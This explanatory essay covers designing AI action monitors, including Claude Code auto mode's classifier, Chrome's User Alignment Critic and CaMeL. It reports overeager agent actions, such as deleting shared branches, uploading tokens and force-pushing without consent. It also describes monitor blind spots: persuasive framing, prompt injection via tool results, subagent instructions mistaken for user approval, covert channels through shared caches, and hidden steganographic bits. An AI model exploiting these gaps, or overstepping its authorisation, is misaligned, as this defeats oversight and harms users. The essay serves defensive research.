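# Restricting what an AI monitor sees, and whether this keeps it independent of the task

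## What a monitor is told and what makes it independent

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software tools, for example by editing files, sending messages or moving money. Agents take more steps than a person can follow, so developers often use a second model to check the first. This second model, called the monitor, examines the agent's actions or outputs and can flag, block or score them. A check is one question the monitor has to answer, such as whether the user authorised a deletion.

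Task content is everything that belongs to the work being monitored: the goals, the documents, the intermediate results, and the agent's own reasoning and explanations. Developers can pass all of it to the monitor, or they can practise input restriction and pass only the information that a check requires. Input restriction is meant to prevent the agent's account of its work from swaying the monitor, which never sees that account, but it may also withhold a fact the monitor needs.

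### A supplier payment

Consider an invented company whose agent prepares payments to suppliers. The agent reads an invoice from a printing firm, Halden Print, looks up the firm's bank details and drafts a transfer of €18,400 from the marketing budget. Marta Ruiz owns that budget. Before the transfer goes to the bank, a monitor must decide whether Ruiz approved this payee and this amount. For that it needs:

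- the payee's name, the account number and the amount in the drafted transfer;
- the company's record of who owns the marketing budget;
- the approval itself: who gave it, when, and for which payee, account and amount;
- whether Ruiz has since withdrawn the approval, or an earlier payment has already used it up.

The company can withhold information the monitor does not need. This includes the finance team's instructions to the agent, the supplier's emails about late payment, the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) and the covering note in which the agent describes the payment as routine and urgent. It also includes the invoice, although a different check would need the invoice to establish whether the printing firm delivered what it charged for.

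### Four kinds of independence

People may mean any of four things when they call a reviewer independent. A monitor has independence of information if its verdict depends on task content only through the information the check requires. It has independence of incentive if it has no stake in the agent's success and does not answer to anyone who does. It has independence of origin if it is a different model with different training. It has independence of error if, in practice, its failures do not coincide with the agent's. If the agent drafts 5 payments in 100 wrongly and the monitor misjudges 10 in 100, with independent errors about 1 payment in 200 is wrong and still gets through. If the monitor misjudges every payment the agent gets wrong, all 5 in 100 get through.

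Engineering standards have mostly treated independence as a matter of how organisations are separated. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), IEEE Std 1012 defines technical, managerial and financial independence, and calls verification independent only if the organisation doing it is independent of the developer in all three ways. The paper argues that these are proxies for a statistical property, and that they stop being reliable when organisations share a model. Two organisations can be separate in all three ways, yet license the same language model and have the same blind spots. The paper concludes that engineers must measure independence on the actual pair of systems.

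*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) divides independence differently for language models. A reviewer has context independence if it has no access to the conversation that produced the work, and temporal independence if it has no memory of earlier review rounds. Both are kinds of independence of information. Structural independence means that the reviewer is not subordinate to the model under review, which is close to independence of incentive. Model independence is independence of origin, though the paper warns that using a different model does not guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors. The scheme leaves out independence of error, which is reasonable because nobody can build it in as a design feature.

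Input restriction directly changes what information a monitor has. It cannot change the monitor's origin, because withholding a file does not alter the model's weights. It also does little to change incentives, since a monitor rewarded in training for letting tasks finish will still tend to do so, however little it reads. One possible exception is a monitor's bias towards its own output. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites earlier work in which model evaluators recognised and favoured their own output, but a monitor that receives only an account number, an amount and an approval record has very little prose to recognise as its own.

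Restricting what a monitor sees prevents only some of the errors it would share with the agent. It prevents those caused by both reading the same misleading email, but not those that arise because both models would misread the same approval record. *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes code from a contract while another writes tests from the same contract without seeing the code. The paper acknowledges that this is not formal independence, since both models may have learned from similar data and the contract they share may be incomplete. Some evidence suggests that this is a practical concern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports a finding by Goel and colleagues that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. It also reports two 2026 studies that repeated a classic experiment on whether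 separately written programs fail on the same inputs, and found substantial common failures among coding agents.

### The formal statement

Let X be the input supplied to the monitor, T the task content, V the verdict and Y the true answer to the check. Independence of information then has a short definition: V is independent of T given X, written V ⊥ T | X. For all values,

P(V = v | X = x, T = t) = P(V = v | X = x).

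Once X is fixed, knowing the rest of the file does not help predict the verdict. The verdict can still vary with the task through X, and it should. For example, the verdict should change if a draft is for €81,400 instead of €18,400.

A monitor that receives only X meets this condition by construction. Its verdict is V = g(X, R), where g is the model with its fixed weights and R stands for the random numbers used in generating text, which have nothing to do with the payment. Therefore

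P(V = v | X = x, T = t) = P(g(x, R) = v | X = x, T = t) = P(g(x, R) = v) = P(V = v | X = x).

The middle step uses only the fact that R is independent of X and T, not any property of g, so even a monitor that is easily fooled satisfies the condition. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) also defines monitors by their inputs. Its output monitor draws a label from a distribution that depends only on the prompt and the output.

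The derivation assumes that X is the only path from the task to the monitor, which is easy to get wrong in real software. *OpenSkill* (2026), a system in which language-model agents develop new skills for themselves, runs its verifier in a fresh session without the creator's conversation, reasoning or code. But some history of the work still reaches the verifier, because it shares a container with the creator and receives its own test script and list of failures from earlier rounds.

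A shared store can carry more information between agents than its designers expect. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and a key-value store that the prompt presented as the agent's own workspace. Two of the agents held complementary halves of one computation, and no prompt mentioned that other agents existed. Both submitted the correct joint answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and in 47 of 50 in a second, separately built version. When the store was made private behind the same interface, joint success fell to 0 of 50 in both versions. They also cite a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI evaluations, supposedly isolated from one another, used a shared package cache to exchange messages. For a monitor, any cache, log folder or memory service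 that it can read and the agent can write to is part of X, even if nobody listed it there.

### Framing and insufficiency

Even when T can affect V only through X, V ⊥ T | X is a weaker guarantee than it seems. If the company sends the monitor the whole file, then X = T, and the condition holds trivially but gives no protection. The condition is useful only if X is limited to what the check requires, and a designer cannot work out what that is from the equation.

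The same problem can arise more subtly when X is short but the agent wrote it. Suppose the monitor receives the approval as a one-line summary, "Ruiz has signed off the Halden account as usual." The monitor sees only X, so the equation holds, but the line contains no evidence of an approval for €18,400, and its tone suggests that none is necessary. This is framing, wording that suggests a verdict without adding evidence for it. If E is the evidence in X and F is the framing, the designers also want V ⊥ F | E, meaning that the verdict should not change when the wording changes but the evidence does not. Choosing the monitor's inputs cannot guarantee this as long as F is among them, because it depends on how the model responds to wording, so somebody has to test it.

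A better source for X helps. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that when a system fully controls a channel, analysing that channel more deeply does not protect an overseer against concealment, and that the overseer needs a channel the system cannot influence. A log that the model cannot write to is such a channel, but the model's own written explanation is not. In the payment case, software should fetch the approval straight from the company's approvals system. The agent may still have influenced the approval, since Ruiz may have given it in reply to a request that the agent drafted.

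The other gap concerns Y. A monitor can answer the check correctly only if X is sufficient, which means Y ⊥ T | X, so once X is known, the task content adds no information about the true answer. Suppose the approvals system stores approvals but not withdrawals. Of 1,000 payments with a matching approval on record, Ruiz has withdrawn her approval for 40 by email, and the monitor's input is the same for all 1,000. If the monitor passes everything, 40 bad payments go out. If it blocks a tenth of the payments at random, it will on average stop 4 bad ones and 96 good ones. Whatever share it blocks, it will on average block the same share of good and bad payments, because its input doesn't distinguish them.

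Adding more monitors does not fix this. *What Lies Beyond Perception* states as a theorem that an added monitor contributes only if it distinguishes situations that the existing monitors together cannot. A second model from another developer might notice a digit that the first one misread, but it cannot find the withdrawal if it receives the same X.

Closing one of the two gaps tends to widen the other. To make X sufficient, a designer has to add the email thread that contains the withdrawal, but that thread also contains the supplier's pleading and perhaps the agent's replies, so the monitor is exposed to framing again.

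### The case for telling the monitor more

There is a respectable argument that withholding information from a decision-maker is always a mistake. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. He gave the example of a bet on a horse called Eclipse. The chance of a win given the jockey and the chance given the jockey and much else are each correct relative to their evidence, so what makes the second a better guide? The statistician I. J. Good replied with a theorem in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs that theorem and its forerunners, which are an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson and a proof in Leonard Savage's 1954 textbook.

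Good's reasoner must choose among acts A_j without knowing which hypothesis H_i is true, and u_ij is the utility of act j if hypothesis i holds. The reasoner may first make a free observation with possible results E_k. Define

f(j, k) = Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij,

which is what act j contributes to expected utility through the cases where the result is k. A reasoner who does not look has to pick one act for all results, and can expect max_j Σ_k f(j, k). A reasoner who looks picks the best act for each result, and can expect Σ_k max_j f(j, k). The second sum is never the smaller, because choosing separately for each result leaves open the option of choosing the same act every time. The two are equal only when a single act is best whatever the result.

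Suppose that, among the 1,000 payments, each one wrongly released adds a loss of 100 units and each one wrongly blocked adds 5. With the approval record alone, releasing everything gives an expected loss of 40 × 100 = 4,000 and blocking everything gives 960 × 5 = 4,800, so an ideal monitor releases everything. Now suppose it can also read the email threads at no added loss, and that they reveal 30 of the 40 withdrawals and never falsely suggest one. The monitor blocks those 30 payments, which reduces the expected loss to 1,000. An ideal monitor that sees both T and X never has a higher expected loss than one that sees only X.

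AI alignment research includes a related argument about informed oversight, a problem posed by the researcher Paul Christiano. An overseer grades an agent's actions, and the agent learns to earn good grades. Taylor et al. (2016), following Christiano, explain that an overseer more intelligent than the agent can still miss bad actions, because some are easier to carry out than to detect. A system that writes novels can plagiarise one and disguise the copying, and a more intelligent overseer may have no practical way to find the original. They also describe a system that draws cats and may hide encrypted messages in the lowest-order bits of the image. An overseer without the private key cannot distinguish those bits from random noise.

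*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out a formal version in which agent A produces an action y and receives a reward B(y) from an overseer B, who wants A to maximise a true value U(y). Training works as intended if, from A's point of view, B(y) is as good an estimate of U(y) as any. This fails when A has had thoughts that B has not. The post's proposed remedy, which it calls only an attempt, is close to the opposite of input restriction, since B sees A's thought processes as well as the action so that it can use all the information A has.

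The payment agent can easily have such knowledge. It may have copied Halden Print's account number from an email that came from an unverified address last week and announced new bank details. A monitor that compares only the payee's name and the amount with the approval finds that both match.

In informed oversight, however, the overseer's grade trains the agent, so the overseer has to judge whether an action is good in every respect that matters. Almost anything the agent knows may be relevant to that judgment. The monitor in the payment case only has to establish what Ruiz approved. If the approval record includes the account number, the monitor can detect the mismatch without knowing where the agent found the new one. The argument therefore does not require every monitor to see everything, but the designer must show that whatever the agent knows and the monitor does not is irrelevant to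 the question the monitor has to answer.

### Why withholding can still help

Good's theorem is about an ideal reasoner. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* lists its strict conditions: the reasoner will certainly choose the act with the highest expected utility, its preferences do not change, it revises its beliefs by the rules of probability, and the observation costs nothing. Wheeler quotes the thought that made the result seem almost obvious to Savage, that "the person is free to ignore the observation". A language model cannot be relied on to ignore text in its input, because that text affects its output. Telling it to disregard a paragraph does not remove the paragraph, but only adds more text to the input.

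*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* distinguishes an ideal monitor, which has perfect knowledge of the system, from a practical one that people build, typically another language model. The input limits how accurate any monitor can be, and a practical monitor falls short of that limit when it doesn't make full use of the input. Withholding task content cannot raise this limit and may lower it, but it can still make a practical monitor more accurate if the monitor interprets the remaining input well enough to outweigh any loss of information.

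Suppose the 1,000 payments are joined by another 60 that have no approval on record, each with a note from the agent saying that Ruiz agreed by telephone. The restricted monitor never receives the notes and blocks all 60, but it releases the 40 withdrawn payments. A monitor with the full file catches 30 of those 40 and misses 10. If it accepts the notes in more than 30 of the 60 cases, it releases more bad payments in total than the restricted monitor, even though it has more information. How often real monitors accept such notes has to be measured. The OpenSkill and Meta-Engineering Harnesses papers both cite confirmation bias as the reason for hiding the creator's reasoning from the verifier, and Anthropic's Claude Code has a permission check that never reads the agent's reasoning.

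Good's theorem has another exception, in which information can harm even someone who reads it well, because someone else reacts to her having it. Wheeler describes a game, due to Martin Osborne, in which a player earns 2 if neither side knows the state of the world, but at most 1.5 if she alone learns it and her opponent knows that she has. Once informed, she would never make the move that had made cooperation worthwhile for her opponent, so the opponent stops cooperating. Monitors can be in a similar position. If an agent's training or an outside attacker can shape the covering notes, a monitor known to read them creates pressure for the notes to become persuasive, whereas a monitor that never reads them does not.

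All this favours withholding the covering note more than withholding the withdrawal. Often the company can add a field for withdrawals to the approvals system and pass that field to the monitor, so that the monitor sees the record and any withdrawal without the rest of the thread.

### Coordination conditions

A transfer of €18,400 to Halden Print looks the same whether or not Ruiz approved it. Whether she approved it is a fact about how she, the agent and the company relate to each other. A coordination condition is a fact about how the parties to a piece of work relate to each other that must hold before an action is proper. These conditions include authorisation, ownership of the thing the action affects, a complete handoff from one party to the next, and respect for a limit that several parties share.

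The term builds on Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston's 1994 paper *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, which defined coordination as managing dependencies between activities, so activities that don't depend on each other need no coordination. The paper lists common dependencies and ways to manage them. Activities that share a limited resource need budgets, priority rules or a manager's decision. When one activity must come before another, they need sequencing and notification. When one activity produces something another uses, the product has to arrive and be usable.

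Ruiz's approval is a prerequisite in this sense, and the marketing budget is a shared resource. Two agents might each draft a payment that fits within the budget, but the two payments together could exceed it. In a handoff, what is handed over must both arrive and be usable. Ownership has no entry of its own in Malone and Crowston's catalogue, which they did not intend to be exhaustive, but it is naturally seen as the result of an earlier decision about who controls a resource. Coordination in their sense is a process, and a coordination condition is the state that process should have produced by the time the agent acts. A monitor can therefore check whether the condition holds.

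Contact between two parties does not show that they coordinated. Abrahamsson and colleagues distinguished an agent's reading of another agent's entry from coordination in Malone and Crowston's stricter sense, which requires managing a dependency. In one of their runs, two agents with unrelated problems stored their answers under the same name. One of them read back the other's answer, 77, noted that it was wrong and submitted its own, 52. Information passed between the agents, but they managed no dependency. Likewise, a log entry showing that the payment agent opened Ruiz's approval page is not evidence that she approved anything.

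A restricted monitor has difficulty checking conditions of this kind. *When Does a Second Model Help?* describes a severe restriction in which the reviewer receives only the finished work, without the original prompt or requirements, and has to judge it on its merits. Such a reviewer can find a bug in a program, but it cannot determine whether Ruiz approved a payment, because the drafted transfer does not contain that information. The monitor needs a record from outside the action. If that record is in an approvals system that the agent cannot write to, the evidence is separate from the agent's words. Without such a system, the only evidence of authorisation may be a sentence that the user typed into the same conversation that holds the agent's reasoning, its explanations and the contents of every file it opened. A designer who wants to restrict the monitor's input then has to split up that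 conversation and establish who wrote each piece.

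## Claude Code's permission check, which never reads the agent's reasoning

The AI company Anthropic had to split up a conversation in this way when it built auto mode for Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In its manual setting, Claude Code asks the user before taking most of these actions. Users accept 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time they stop paying close attention. Users who wanted no interruptions could switch the requests off, but this also removed the protection. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic announced auto mode on 24 March 2026, according to dsebastien's *Claude Code Auto Mode*.

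Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents with its agents. In one incident, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project's code) from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. It tuned the classifier to overeager actions and to honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy, though the classifier should also block harmful actions with other causes. The classifier therefore mainly has to determine whether an action was authorised, as with Ruiz's approval of the payment, except that a programmer at a terminal has no approvals system.

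### From tool call to verdict

In auto mode, Claude Code sorts each tool call (a command that the agent issues to outside software) into one of three tiers.

1. It allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and specific commands that the user has approved in advance. It suspends advance approvals that are broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as permission for any Python command, because the classifier would otherwise never receive the most dangerous commands.
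2. It allows the agent to write and edit files inside the project directory. Anthropic's reasons are that routine coding should not have to wait for a classifier and that the user can review these edits through version control.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, file operations outside the project and the launch of further agents.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no in a single token, without reasoning, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The action runs unless this stage flags it, in which case a second stage examines the same input with the same prompt, except that the final instruction asks for careful reasoning. Most actions clear the first stage, so the second runs only occasionally. The second stage can correct false alarms, but it never examines actions that the first stage allowed.

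The classifier's instructions are to judge an action by what it would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to judge what the script does. More than twenty block rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security and interfering with other people's resources. The classifier must also treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

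### What the classifier receives

In the original design, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's prose, the descriptions attached to tool calls, and the tool results, which are what the outside software returned. If Ruiz were the user in the payment example, the classifier would read her messages and the drafted transfer, but not the invoice, the supplier's emails or the covering note.

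Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. An agent might write that the user "implicitly approved" an action earlier, or that a target is definitely its own. Anthropic gives no separate reason for removing the descriptions, but they can also present an action in a slanted way.

The permission check removes tool results because hostile text enters the conversation through them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still block the action because the user did not ask for the passwords to go there. Since the agent does read tool results, a separate probe scans them and warns the agent when something looks like a prompt injection.

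The classifier still sees some of the agent's wording, because the agent writes the tool calls. A commit message (the note that accompanies a change to the code) or a file name can contain an excuse for the action. The design also does little for independence of origin. At launch the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* listed Sonnet 4.6 among the models that could serve as the agent, so the same model could fill both roles.

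Anthropic has since changed what the classifier receives. According to its current documentation, the classifier no longer gets read-only lookups such as searches, but it does get CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. This file can come from the project itself, so anyone who can change the project can use it to influence the classifier. Anthropic does not let the classifier take its rules from settings files inside the project, because the same people could then insert permissions. The documented restrictions apply to the requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier, but in many sessions Anthropic's servers now review the actions instead, as part of the session's ordinary model requests.

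### The comparison of inputs

Anthropic chose the classifier's original input partly on principle and partly by testing alternatives. When it also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, performance fell on its test set of overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because it had no record of the request. Anthropic settled on user messages plus tool calls.

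This is direct evidence that a practical monitor can do worse with more information, but it is thin because Anthropic gives no figures for the comparison. The test set contained 52 actions, so two extra misses would raise the miss rate by almost 4 percentage points. Without the figures, readers cannot tell whether the drop in performance was larger than chance would produce.

The comparison also cannot show what caused the fall, because Anthropic reports adding the agent's prose and the tool results together. Anthropic's two explanations are that a shorter transcript is easier to read and that it leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. A better model or a tidier transcript might solve a length problem without withholding anything. Solving a framing problem would require withholding the agent's prose, though plain tool results might be harmless. Adding each on its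 own, and then adding neutral text of the same length, would have come closer to identifying the cause.

### Error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. It used the first, 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, to measure the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions that the classifier blocks. It used the other two to measure the false negative rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that the classifier lets through. One has 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and the other has 1,000 synthetic attempts to send confidential data outside.

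| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real overeager actions) | Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode tolerable to use by reducing false alarms from about 850 of the 10,000 calls to about 40. But it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged, roughly 5 of the 52.

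Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It corresponds to about 9 misses in 52, which leaves a wide margin of error. With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula for a 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

which gives about 9% to 30%. The true rate for actions of this kind could be around one in eleven or nearly one in three.

Anthropic tuned the first stage on the same overeager actions that make up the test set, so the rates may be somewhat optimistic for new ones. The test set also includes only actions that somebody noticed. If unnoticed actions are also harder for the classifier to catch, its true miss rate is higher than the measured one.

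### Recognising danger but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent force-pushes, overwriting the branch's history on the server, which the user never mentioned. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

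Removing the agent's prose cannot prevent this error, because the user wrote the misleading sentence. The input may still be sufficient, since it includes the words "Clean up the PR" and a careful reader could see that they don't authorize a force-push.

Anthropic now documents that an approval counts only if the user names both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" is not enough without the name of the branch. An approval covers one action unless the user grants it as a standing permission. A prohibition such as "don't push" should make the classifier block every push until the user lifts it, though the prohibition can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic also provides "hard deny" rules that no approval overrides.

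The most detailed outside test of consent came soon after the launch. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for four maintenance jobs: deleting branches, cancelling cluster jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. A fixed rule determined what each request authorised. For example, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covered job-dev-4812-a but not its neighbour job-dev-4812-s. The researchers ran Claude Code in auto mode on these requests and judged each of the 253 actions that changed something.

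Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions (81.0%). Of those, 51 were edits inside the project, which skip the classifier by design. The benchmark somewhat overstates this gap because it stored the state of its simulated systems in project files, and the agent edited those files when the expected command was missing. Ordinary source code offers fewer such opportunities, although some real projects keep the configuration of live systems in project files.

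The classifier itself reviewed 160 actions. It blocked 27 of the 91 unauthorised ones (29.7%) and 22 of the 69 authorised ones (31.9%), so on this set its verdicts were practically useless for telling the two apart. Retries of blocked commands inflate the figure for authorised actions somewhat. Auto mode blocked more actions of both kinds when a request concerned production systems instead of development systems. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier responds to how broad or risky a command looks, without checking that the user authorised the particular target.

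They warn against comparing their rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They used another Claude model to judge the actions, and a human annotator agreed with it on 44 of 50. Even with these reservations, the test shows that the classifier's accuracy depends heavily on how clearly the user has stated their intent. Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that the classifier might allow risky actions when that intent was ambiguous.

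### Delegation to a subagent

Claude Code can hand part of a task to a subagent, which is another agent with its own conversation. That conversation opens with an instruction from the main agent, where a user's message would normally be. For example, a user might ask why the nightly build is slow, and the main agent might then tell a subagent to delete the old build files on a shared server. To a classifier that reads only the subagent's conversation, that instruction looks like an explicit order from the user.

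Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the agent delegates a task, while the user's real messages are still available for comparison, and the classifier can refuse the handoff. The subagent's monitor could not do this check later because it lacks the earlier conversation. Its input is insufficient in the sense of section 1, because the same instruction could follow from a user who ordered the deletion or from one who only asked a question.

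While the subagent works, each of its actions passes through the same three tiers. When the subagent finishes, the classifier checks again, because a prompt injection may have redirected it after it started with a harmless task. The classifier reviews the subagent's full history of actions and, according to Anthropic's current documentation, its final report. It therefore reads some prose written by an agent, but only after that agent has finished. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report to the main agent, with a warning at the top. The warning may stop the main agent from trusting a corrupted report, but it cannot reverse harm the subagent has already done, such as a deletion.

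The first check is therefore important. If the classifier lets through an instruction to force-push to a named branch, that instruction will appear to meet the strict standard for approvals inside the subagent's conversation, even though no user gave it.

### The evidence published in August 2026

Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published a week earlier, presents new evidence from both Anthropic's own studies and outside testers. On 22 October, Anthropic added that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans.

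In the largest of its studies, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused only 6 commands that auto mode allowed. They also became less attentive, and the share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

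This is good evidence that the classifier notices obvious danger more reliably than a person who has been clicking "approve" for an hour. It is weaker evidence about real users, who risk losing their own files. The study used plainly dangerous commands, so it also provides little evidence about mistakes over consent, which caused most of the misses Anthropic had examined earlier.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users choose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the technology company Gusto who turns off auto mode when he works on production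 infrastructure and checks each tool call himself. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more work in which serious harm is possible, and part of the gap will come from the kind of work rather than the classifier.

Two outside organisations also tested auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tested the classifier again with attacks that Anthropic had never received. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the new attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures come from Anthropic. Apollo's own account, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), gives no rates but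 lists questions that monitor developers still face, including what it means for a user to authorise an action and how much information a monitor should receive.

The other organisation, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each in a test that Anthropic commissioned. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The classifier contributed little to this result, because only 0.09% of the attacks on average succeeded against the latest Claude models with all permission checks switched off. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

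Later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that did get past auto mode, as Willison (2026) noted on his blog. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the attack succeeded in three or four runs out of five, depending on the configuration. The samples are tiny, but they show that the zero result does not hold for attacks designed for auto mode.

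### Facts that only tool results contain

Removing tool results protects against prompt injection but hides where the agent got its information, a tradeoff Anthropic openly accepts. Suppose the agent cancels "job abc123", a name the user never mentioned. The agent may have found the name in the cluster's list of jobs, or it may have invented it. The classifier cannot tell which, because the tool call is the same in both cases.

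The classifier's rules compensate for the missing reasoning by erring toward blocking. In one logged incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name. Auto mode would now block this, since the job might belong to someone else. But such a rule also obstructs an agent that looked up the right job.

For some actions, Anthropic has found a solution with fewer drawbacks. The classifier blocks a forced deletion if the command names its target only through a variable whose value the classifier cannot find. According to Anthropic, the block clears when the agent repeats the command with the actual path written out. This gives the classifier the missing path without showing it any tool results. The check also doesn't depend on the agent being honest about the path, because the computer will delete the path written in the command.

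In other cases software can supply the fact directly. Anthropic says it strengthened the classifier after Apollo's attacks mainly by giving it more context about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Claude Code also runs a status command before an action that might discard unsaved work, and gives the classifier the result. These additions are specific facts about the environment, and Anthropic still withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier.

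*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) helps show why the kind of information matters. It begins with the command "make clean && make", which normally removes old build files and recompiles the program. A file in the project determines what "clean" deletes, which may be only build files in one project and the source code in another. If that file existed before the agent started, its contents never appear in the agent's tool calls.

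The test used 102 tasks in which a user makes a harmless request and the tool that the agent runs secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Auto mode used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier in this test. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode on, compared with 71.6% with no check. Auto mode blocked a command in 3.9% of the harmless twins.

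Wu and colleagues then varied the input of an approver of their own, which used the same model.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue, including tool results | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command and report of observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full dialogue and report of observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

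Their software produces the report of effects by first running the command in an isolated copy of the project and recording which files change and what the command tries to send over the network. Without the report, showing the approver the full dialogue made it block more commands, both dangerous and harmless. With the report, the approver did best when it received only the report and the command.

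That last result is based on 8 harmful outcomes against 1, from a single run of each task. The tasks also suited a narrow input. No user would have wanted the hidden deletions, so the approver could recognise them as wrong without knowing what the user had asked for. But a user may ask to delete old source files, and the same deletion would be a disaster in another project. To judge such a deletion, the approver needs the user's own words as well as a report of the effects.

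## Chrome's action check, which sees only a description of the action

Google's Chrome browser has an agent, built on Gemini models, that clicks, types and moves between websites for the user. A planning model reads the pages and decides what the agent does next, so hostile text on a page can redirect the agent. In December 2025 Google announced a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, which reviews each proposed action before Chrome carries it out. The critic works from the user's stated goal and a short description of the action.

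*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how the check works. The planning model proposes an action, such as clicking a button. The critic receives metadata about the action, compares it with the user's goal, and approves or vetoes it. After a veto, the critic sends feedback to the planning model, which revises its plan. If the failures continue, the planning model can hand control back to the user. Parker does not say how many failures this takes.

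The number matters because each retry gives a misled planning model another chance to get a harmful action past the critic. If the critic missed 5% of harmful proposals and its errors were independent across attempts, the probability that at least one of three harmful proposals passed would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Repeating an identical proposal would raise the probability less, since the critic would tend to judge it the same way each time, but the feedback encourages the planning model to try something different.

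### Keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides

Parker names the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, as inspirations for the critic. Willison (2023) introduced the pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* because he worried that an assistant reading a user's email might find a message telling it to delete everything. He proposed splitting the assistant into a privileged model, which plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. Software stores the quarantined model's answers in named variables, so the privileged model can pass an answer to a tool without reading it.

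CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) builds on this pattern. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program, using only the user's request. In one of the paper's examples, the program reads the messages in a channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends a note about a meeting to that address. The privileged model writes the program before the quarantined model reads the messages, which fixes the control flow, so a hostile message in the channel cannot add a step.

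The hostile message can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

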